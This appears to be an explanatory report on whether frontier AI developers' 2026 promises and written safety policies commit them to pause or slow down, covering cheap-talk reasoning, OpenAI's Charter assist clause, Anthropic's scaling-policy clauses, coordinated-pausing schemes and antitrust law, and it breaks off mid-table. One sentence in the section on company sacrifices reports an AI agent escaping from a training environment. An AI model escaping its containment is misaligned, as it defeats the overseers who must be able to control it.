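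### Two statements on 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called pausing infeasible and undesirable. He cited the danger of authoritarian states reaching powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely. If Chinese developers verifiably stopped too, only the first of these reasons would disappear, so it is hard for a rival to know whether the June offer still stands. Amodei may have called a pause infeasible only because he expects nobody to meet Anthropic's condition, but calling it undesirable suggests that Anthropic might not want one even if somebody did.

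He did propose a law that could stop individual projects. It would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to go past each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather superintelligence not be built if building it meant people lost control of their future.

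They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, which would require a developer to stop at the limit if it couldn't show adequate safeguards, but the limit can't take effect until somebody sets a number.

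| Speaker, 2026 | Condition | Promise or proposal | Stop or slower pace? | Verification first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Other companies and countries pause | Would support a pause | Stop | Not specified |
| Amodei, January | None | None; would prefer a slower pace | Slower | Not specified |
| Anthropic, June | Other frontier developers slow or stop | Expects that it would slow or pause | Either | Yes |
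| Hassabis, July | A standards body finds major risks | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Slower | Tests of models, not of restraint |
| Altman, July | Models become more capable | None; "we may have to pace" | Slower | Not specified |
| Employees' letter, July | None | Asks the US government to support tools for pacing | Slower | The tools come first |
| Amodei, September | Rivals and governments coordinate | Limits on the rate of progress; evaluators at once | Slower | Yes, with evaluators' help |
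| Amodei, November | Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely | Would stop | Stop | No |
| Altman and Brockman, November | A model would pass an agreed limit without adequate safeguards | Developers stay below the limit | Stop at each limit | Proof of safeguards; no checker named |

No rival or court could enforce any of these statements, but Anthropic has at least begun to act on its promise by working with evaluators. Of the speakers in the table, only Hassabis in January and Anthropic in June said they would support or join a pause if a rival paused.

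### Do such promises carry information?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't bind the sender or directly make them worse off. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want to coordinate, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use. It is harder to rely on for a pause. A developer that sincerely wants a pause will say that it would stop if the others did, but a developer that plans to keep going has reason to say the same thing, because it benefits if its rivals believe this and stop.

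Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company would really pause. If sincere companies make a conditional promise 90 percent of the time and bluffers 60 percent of the time, hearing the promise raises the rival's estimate to 60 percent. The promise alone would not make pausing worthwhile in the LessWrong model of the AI race, where one version of the game required 62 percent confidence and another required about 81 percent.

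If the company also takes a costly step that half of sincere companies but only a tenth of bluffers would take, the estimate rises to 88 percent, enough for both versions. If the step turns out to be profitable, so that 40 percent of bluffers would take it, the estimate reaches only 65 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why critics and defenders of the companies argue so much about what each step cost.

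An offer to stop only after the others have verifiably stopped also protects a developer that is bluffing, because if every developer makes this offer and waits, nobody learns which of them were sincere.

The June offer was nearly tested in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had paused some of its frontier training and that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Anthropic broke no promise, because only one developer, in one country, had partly stopped, for reasons to do with its own models. But OpenAI now knows that partially pausing its own training is not enough to trigger the offer.

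Schulman signed the employees' letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination, meaning that everyone knows about the need and knows that the others know. In a stag hunt, a developer that privately wants to pause may keep racing only because it thinks no other developer wants to. More than a thousand signatures, some from chief scientists, weaken that belief. Public statements may also make it harder for a company to back out, if employees who joined or stayed because of a promise would leave when the company broke it. Similarly, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that other companies then become more interested in those practices.

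### The critics, and what the companies have given up

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, said of the June statement that Anthropic wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. The Game Of Tomorrow's *What's Happening Now* quotes him calling the statement "cost-free" rhetoric timed for the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before the statement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A recent funding round had valued the company at close to $1 trillion.

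Later events partly support Marcus. Amodei dismissed pausing eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, although he had already ruled out a halt the previous September, while the company was still preparing to sell them. But Anthropic announced its most expensive safety measures after the sale, when it no longer needed them to attract buyers.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, mocked Anthropic in June for warning of catastrophe and then racing ahead. "You want the government to save us from... you," he wrote. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had also drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself and shut out competitors. The economist Luis Garicano, for example, argued that open-weight models threaten the profits of companies like Anthropic, and that a frightened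 public might support banning them and leaving the field to "trusted developers". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing developers' commercial advantage or the American lead.

These accusations are hard to reconcile. Marcus's implies that Anthropic doesn't want anyone to accept its offer, while Garicano's implies that it would profit from rules that slow everyone down and so has a selfish reason to want them adopted. A self-interested company can still mean what it says about a joint slowdown, though the same self-interest might lead it to cheat once the slowdown began. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic. He thought the June proposal was less far-fetched than it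 would have seemed shortly before, because Anthropic, Hassabis and OpenAI had all moved toward stricter review of models.

Both leading companies have also made sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's extra safety monitoring raises its compute use by about 20 percent. In September, the company put off going public for the year while it worked on safety, and it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and used it to argue for shared rules that would keep careful developers from falling behind.

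Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Parekh notes that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

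Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

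ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced. One day's trading cannot show why people bought, and a higher share price doesn't recover the six weeks Anthropic lost. But if investors reward caution, an insincere company has a reason to imitate it, and a delay is then weaker evidence of the company's intentions.

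These sacrifices are evidence that both companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, though none was a response to a rival's pause. Giving up six weeks should be easier when competitors are giving up the same six weeks. A long pause is different, because the longer everyone else has stopped, the more a company could gain by continuing.

Rivals would learn more from a more specific promise. Anthropic could say, for example, that it would stop within a week if evaluators confirmed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had trained no model above a stated level for 30 days. The two companies could then test the promise by giving up a month of training above that level.

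## What do companies' written policies commit them to when a rival is close?

A written policy is harder to disown than a conference remark because anyone can compare its versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have written opposite policies for when a rival draws close. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a careful rival that was about to build AGI. Anthropic promises to hold back only while no rival is close. Neither promise requires the company to pause just because its rivals have paused.

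### OpenAI's assist clause

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in a separate agreement each time, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

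Almost every phrase in the clause needs interpretation, and the Charter doesn't specify who should interpret it. "Value-aligned" presumably means that the project shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone, but the Charter provides no test for that and no standard for "safety-conscious". A published safety policy might be enough, or OpenAI could demand proof that the project's safeguards work. In practice OpenAI would decide whether a project met both conditions, and it has a commercial reason to decide that its competitors don't.

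The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding which work counts and how much supervision a highly autonomous system can need. Deciding whether a project is close also requires a forecast. If OpenAI gives a rival a 45 percent chance of success within two years and the rival's own staff estimate 70 percent, the Charter doesn't settle whose estimate counts. OpenAI could also choose a different trigger, since it offered the two-year figure only as an example.

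The condition that the rival gets close "before we do" has two readings. It could mean that the rival is close and OpenAI hasn't finished, or that the rival is ahead of OpenAI. If a rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70 percent chance, the clause applies under the first reading but not the second. The first reading becomes awkward when several careful projects are close, because OpenAI would have to help all of them while they raced one another.

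It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. It might have to stop training new models, or only stop selling products that compete with the rival's. Assistance could mean lending researchers, handing over compute or sharing safety methods. The details depend on an agreement, so the rival has to want the help. The Charter doesn't specify whether OpenAI would still stop competing if the two sides couldn't agree.

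Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. It was therefore promising both to stay at the front and to stop competing near the end. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the assist clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the clause does little to change OpenAI's incentives if OpenAI alone decides when it applies.

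### Has a rival already triggered it?

By March 2026 some people were arguing that a rival had already triggered the clause. Their argument depends on three premises: that AGI is more likely than not within two years, that a competitor is ahead of OpenAI, and that the competitor is careful and shares OpenAI's values. People who take AI companies' own forecasts seriously may accept the first. Who is ahead depends on the month and the measure, and by August Axios was naming OpenAI and Anthropic together as the leaders. OpenAI can most easily dispute the premise about the competitor's values and care. Critics can show that the clause should apply on reasonable assumptions, but they cannot make OpenAI accept those assumptions.

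OpenAI could also argue that it has already built AGI. The newsletter techtrenches.dev reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI on 3 September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right, no rival can come close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and the clause expired without taking effect. However, Brockman was giving a personal opinion. The newsletter also points out that OpenAI's evidence for Astra consisted of scores on closed problems, such as 98 percent on a very hard mathematics benchmark, which don't show that the model meets the Charter's definition of AGI.

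### What became of the clause

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that left out the assist clause. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. OpenAI may have dropped the clause because helping a single project finish first fits badly with that idea, but a wish to keep competing would explain the change equally well.

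heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the new principles put more weight on economic benefits, such as "universal prosperity", than the Charter had. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work, starting with "democratization".

But OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter. The full text, including the assist clause, was still on its website in mid-August. The company had also made promises about the Charter to two state governments.

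Those promises date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not objecting. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" (*MOU Between OpenAI and California AG*, 2025). OpenAI could argue that leaving the page online satisfies California's condition, but that argument would be harder to make in Delaware, where the company must use the principles.

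In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had objected to the original restructuring plan, treated Delaware's and California's conditions as a fresh commitment to the Charter's assist clause. It quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the campaign also pointed out that the clause isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could still take action if OpenAI disregarded its agreements with them, but they would have to prove that OpenAI had ignored a principle whose main terms it interprets for itself.

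The restructuring might also strengthen the clause, because on safety and security matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the most important concession. The directors couldn't use investors' losses as a reason to refuse to stand aside for a rival if that counts as a safety decision, but they could if it counts as a business decision.

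A safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. That could make OpenAI stop part of its work but wouldn't make it help anyone. The committee's independence from the company matters too. *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wants a pause. He joined in September 2026.

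### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to have adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described this original promise as the first public commitment of its kind. It was a risk condition, so Anthropic would have to hold back if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, regardless of what its rivals were doing. The May 2025 version still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

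A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy made an exception to the promise. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the promise in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

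The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports on the risks. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but won't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

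Anthropic's reason was the collective action problem, an argument against pausing alone that it repeated in June. It added that a careful developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

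Anthropic gave up the promise before the problem it feared had occurred. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". He had talked with Anthropic employees about the policy over several years, and none had told him that it depended on other companies adopting something similar. They had said only that the company would revise it as it learned more. The footnote weakens his claim that the old policy was unconditional, but it made only a narrow exception, while the new policy makes dependence on rivals the general rule.

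*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, was more sympathetic. It judged that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. But it raised the concern that other developers would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

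The argument from honesty has some force, because a promise that Anthropic expected to break under pressure would have misled its rivals about what it would do. But Anthropic had also promised to stop in at least some circumstances without waiting for anyone else. That could give some reassurance to a rival that was afraid of stopping first, and the new version gives less.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause drew criticism again on 18 November 2026, when a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the withdrawn promise. More than a thousand people signed within a week. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its next model at the end of the month, Nolan noted the growing criticism from the AI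 safety community, once the company's closest ally. The delay shows that Anthropic sometimes slows down, so the criticism that it dropped its promise is stronger than the charge that it will never slow down.

### When Anthropic still has to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains what remains of the duty to delay. The policy, which took effect on 8 July, sets out three situations.

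Anthropic's policy includes a lead clause, which applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then be able to argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it can't, it will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

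Anthropic's policy has a matching clause. It applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then at least match their protections, and will delay until it does.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

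Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model. If its nearest competitor is two years behind, the lead clause applies. If Google is a month behind and has strong safeguards, the matching clause applies. But if a reckless developer is also a month behind, neither clause applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and one of its close competitors isn't careful. Anthropic would not have to delay, even though this is the most dangerous of the three situations.

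A single developer can therefore keep the matching clause from taking effect, as one party can block a contract that needs every signature. It can do so without refusing anything, by being close to its rivals and careless about safety.

Uncertainty about competitors also releases Anthropic from its commitments, because the lead clause requires "clear evidence" about competitors and the matching clause requires "strong evidence". Anthropic may have neither kind of evidence if it can't tell how close a secretive competitor is. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. The policy could instead have kept Anthropic bound until it had evidence that a careless rival was close.

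Even the lead clause can delay Anthropic only temporarily, because the lead shrinks while Anthropic waits and the duty ends once the lead is no longer "significant", a word the policy doesn't define. If Anthropic were five months ahead and considered a two-month lead insignificant, it could continue after a three-month pause, whether or not it could show that the model was safe. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, which suggests that the clause will seldom apply for long.

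### How the threshold moved

The lead and matching clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has revised the definition of that term. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is a higher bar, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

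In version 3.4, a model can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. If progress normally multiplies effective compute (which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms) by nine in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 in a year.

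The July revision also excludes from the threshold a case that worried some people at the time, in which AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it down, so the overall rate stays constant. Anthropic argues that such a trend could continue without accelerating. The threshold differs from METR's similar-looking estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, which is narrower than overall capability, and Anthropic compares the current rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, not with the rate a year earlier.

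The wording of the three competitor commitments didn't change between February and July. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It described this as a clarification. The six-week delay of its next model is consistent with this addition, but rivals can't rely on Anthropic to delay again. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by January.

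The appendix does not include Anthropic's public offer of 4 June to slow or pause if others verifiably did. Version 3.4, published a month later, lists five changes, none of which adds the offer. If every rival paused, Anthropic might end up in the lead, and the written policy would then require it to delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong safety argument. After that, it could continue even if its rivals were still paused. Amodei wrote in November that he hopes to formalize the company's recent voluntary steps over time, so later versions may contain more.

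Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker commitment and rely on it the same day. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

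### Lowering safeguards because a rival has none

A developer may doubt that its strong safeguards do much good if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without them, because people can misuse that model instead. Anthropic calls this kind of argument a marginal risk analysis. It compares the danger a company's models add with the danger other companies' models would create anyway.

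Anthropic allows itself to proceed on this basis even when it considers industry-wide risk high. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These requirements make the reasoning more visible, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

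The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy behind its pause on Astra, had a narrower clause. If another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. It first had to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these terms may have changed.

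Google DeepMind was less specific. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company might not adopt them unless other developers did too. It did not say how many others had to take part, or promise to keep the company's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful developer.

OpenAI's clause offers the best protection against a race to the bottom because it sets a minimum level of safeguards. But a careless competitor determines that minimum, and staying slightly above it may not be very safe. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one reckless developer creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and four others each relax their safeguards and add one percentage point. Each of the four can truthfully say it added little risk compared with the reckless developer, but together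 they have raised the total to 14 percent.

In each of these policies, the company that made the commitment also judges whether its condition holds.

| Commitment | Trigger | Judge | Duty | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assist clause, 2018 | A careful, value-aligned project is close to AGI before OpenAI | Nobody named; in practice OpenAI | Stop competing and help | Dispute the rival's values, care or closeness; fail to agree on terms |
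| Anthropic's earlier promise, 2023 to February 2026 | A model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Don't train or deploy it | From 2024, lower the safeguards if a rival lacks them |
| Anthropic's lead clause, 2026 | A highly capable model, with no competitor close | Anthropic | Delay until a strong safety argument exists | Lose the significant lead, or lack clear evidence of one |
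| Anthropic's matching clause, 2026 | All close competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic | Match them, delaying if necessary | One close competitor is careless, or the evidence is weak |
| Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards, 2026 | A competitor has a much better one at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | Make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic's marginal risk rules, 2026 | Industry risk is high and Anthropic relies on comparisons to proceed | Chief executive and scaling officer; board and trust if the argument is central | Explain the comparison and advocate regulation | Anthropic may proceed |
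| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Announce any reduction and stay more protective than the rival | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | None specified | It may not adopt the safeguards itself |

The assist clause and the lead clause could work together. If OpenAI decided that Anthropic was careful and close to AGI, and stopped competing with it, Anthropic might gain the clear lead that obliges it to delay until it can argue that its model is safe. OpenAI's restraint would then allow time for safety work rather than only helping Anthropic win. But this works only if Google and every other competitor, including those in China, are well behind. If one of them is close and careless, Anthropic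 could accept OpenAI's help and continue without slowing down.

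## What agreements among developers have been drafted, and would they be lawful?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when their written commitments apply. Two proposals, neither in force, would change that. Under a 2023 scheme, a failed safety test at one developer would stop similar work at the others. A 2026 proposal would have researchers stop work together, with or without their employers' consent. An agreement among the companies might be illegal, because US antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing to produce less.

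### Coordinated pausing, step by step

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) sets out what developers should do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. It came out six months after the open letter.

Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. Less capable models are exempt.

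If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, delays any scheduled training runs, and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any of those that customers already use, and publishes no related research, so that others can't quickly build the same thing. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so members would have to keep their frontier models closed.

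The other developers then hear about the failure from the developer itself, a public announcement or a third party such as an auditor. They also pause their work on similar models.

During the pause, the developer isolates the model and guards it against theft. It finds out why the model failed, tries to make it safer, and adds controls on who can use it and how. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

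They leave two important definitions open. One is what counts as failing. The threshold has to be high because a pause is so disruptive, but setting it too high would let dangerous models through. The other is what makes two models similar, which could depend on their design, size, training data or compute. If "similar" meant trained with at least half as much compute, a rival with more efficient methods might build an equally dangerous model with a third as much and never have to stop.

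OpenAI paused Astra in August 2026. If Astra's results had counted as a failure under this scheme, Anthropic too would have had to pause work on any similar model until Astra was safe enough.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the statement didn't cover pausing because of a competitor's test result, which is much harder for a company to accept.

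### Four versions of the scheme

Under voluntary pausing, the version closest to current practice, developers make no promises. They publish their test results, and the public and other researchers press them to pause if the results look bad. Whistleblowers are the main check on cheating. A developer could design tests that its models were sure to pass, and a single developer that ignored the pressure might be enough to cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions.

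In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to pause. They monitor each other, an independent arbitrator settles disputes, and a member that breaks the contract pays a penalty. Courts often can't force a company to keep such a promise, so a member could pay the penalty and carry on. The penalty would have to exceed the value of the lead gained by carrying on, and Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to revenue.

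Developers could instead make separate agreements with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The forum would make pausing a condition of membership and pass on news of failed tests.

With a mutual auditor, every developer hires the same outside organization. It tests all their models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. Even so, the companies would be giving an auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars in revenue.

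The proposal's eventual goal is a pausing requirement, a law obliging developers to have their models tested and to stop if one fails. A regulator could investigate, impose fines and decide when the pause ends. Passing such a law takes time, though, and companies may lobby to weaken it.

Any version that stops competitors gives developers a reason to abuse it. A developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably require several teams to cooperate.

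### Shopping for a lenient auditor

According to one published response to the scheme, developers are unlikely ever to share a single auditor. Auditing is profitable, so several firms would offer it. Each developer would look for an auditor respectable enough to be believed but lenient enough to defer to the developer's own view of its model. Auditors would then compete for clients by being lenient, unless the law required all developers to use the same one. If an auditor ordered a pause, its client might also sue it over lost profits.

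Alaga and Schuett consider a version with several auditors, in which every developer must stop if any auditor reports a failure. That rule limits the damage from lenient auditing when several developers have dangerous models. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and a strict auditor has an 80 percent chance of catching the danger while a lenient one has a 20 percent chance. If four developers choose lenient auditors and one chooses a strict one, the chance that at least one auditor catches the danger is 92 percent. With five lenient auditors, it falls to 67 percent.

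These figures assume that the auditors err independently, but auditors that use similar weak tests will tend to miss the same things. The rule also doesn't help when only the leading developer has a dangerous model, because the chance of catching it is then 80 or 20 percent, depending on which auditor the leader picked. So the objection is strongest at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

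*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

### A pledge by the researchers themselves

A proposal from May 2026 is for an assurance contract among individual researchers instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least a set number of months, once a set number of researchers at each frontier company had made the same promise.

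Pledgers' names would stay secret until enough people had signed. Until then, a website would publish the number of pledgers at each company, with the companies labeled only "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on, so that pledgers could tell when the walkout was getting close. Instead of resigning, pledgers could take leave, walk out, or go to work and do nothing but safety research.

The idea came partly from synthetic biology, where researchers who had pioneered work on mirror life agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

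The proposal lists several obstacles. The organizers would have to confirm that pledgers worked at the companies, but there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address. Pledgers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job. The proposal provisionally counts Alibaba and DeepSeek among the frontier companies, so the walkout could not go ahead if their staff were too afraid to sign. Leaving those two companies out would avoid this, but Western researchers might then be less willing to join.

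One reader objected that progress may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author thought that companies still needed their researchers but agreed that their time to have a major impact might be ending. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and the more research AI does, the more easily a company could continue with only the employees who refused to sign. Researchers who want to use their leverage therefore have reason to act soon, but recruiting enough of them at every company would be slow.

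The same reader estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long walkout would need those developers' staff as well.

Even an unfinished pledge could be informative. Signing the employees' letter in July required little sacrifice, so a promise by hundreds of researchers to stop work would be much better evidence that they thought the danger was serious. If few signed the pledge, that would be an argument against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

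### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever justification the companies offer. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. For example, if all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they can't defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much of it.

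Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court might still apply the rule of reason. Judges sometimes do so, according to Felstead, when they have little experience with a type of arrangement or when a product can't exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can compete.

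A pause might also fail under the rule of reason, because courts may not count safety as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by a failed test, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were neither buyers nor sellers. The distinction is reasonable, but developers can't be sure a judge would accept it.

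Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause effective help prove that the companies had an agreement. A signed commitment shows they agreed. Notices of failed tests record when and why each company stopped, and verification reports confirm that it stopped. Penalties for defection show the companies meant to bind one another. An assurance contract is especially vulnerable to such proof, because each company signs on the condition that its competitors sign too.

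The law also makes it harder to penalize free riders. Alaga and Schuett advise US developers not to retaliate against those that don't take part.

### How the risk varies by version

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low, if there is truly no agreement |
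| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High; a court might find it illegal per se |
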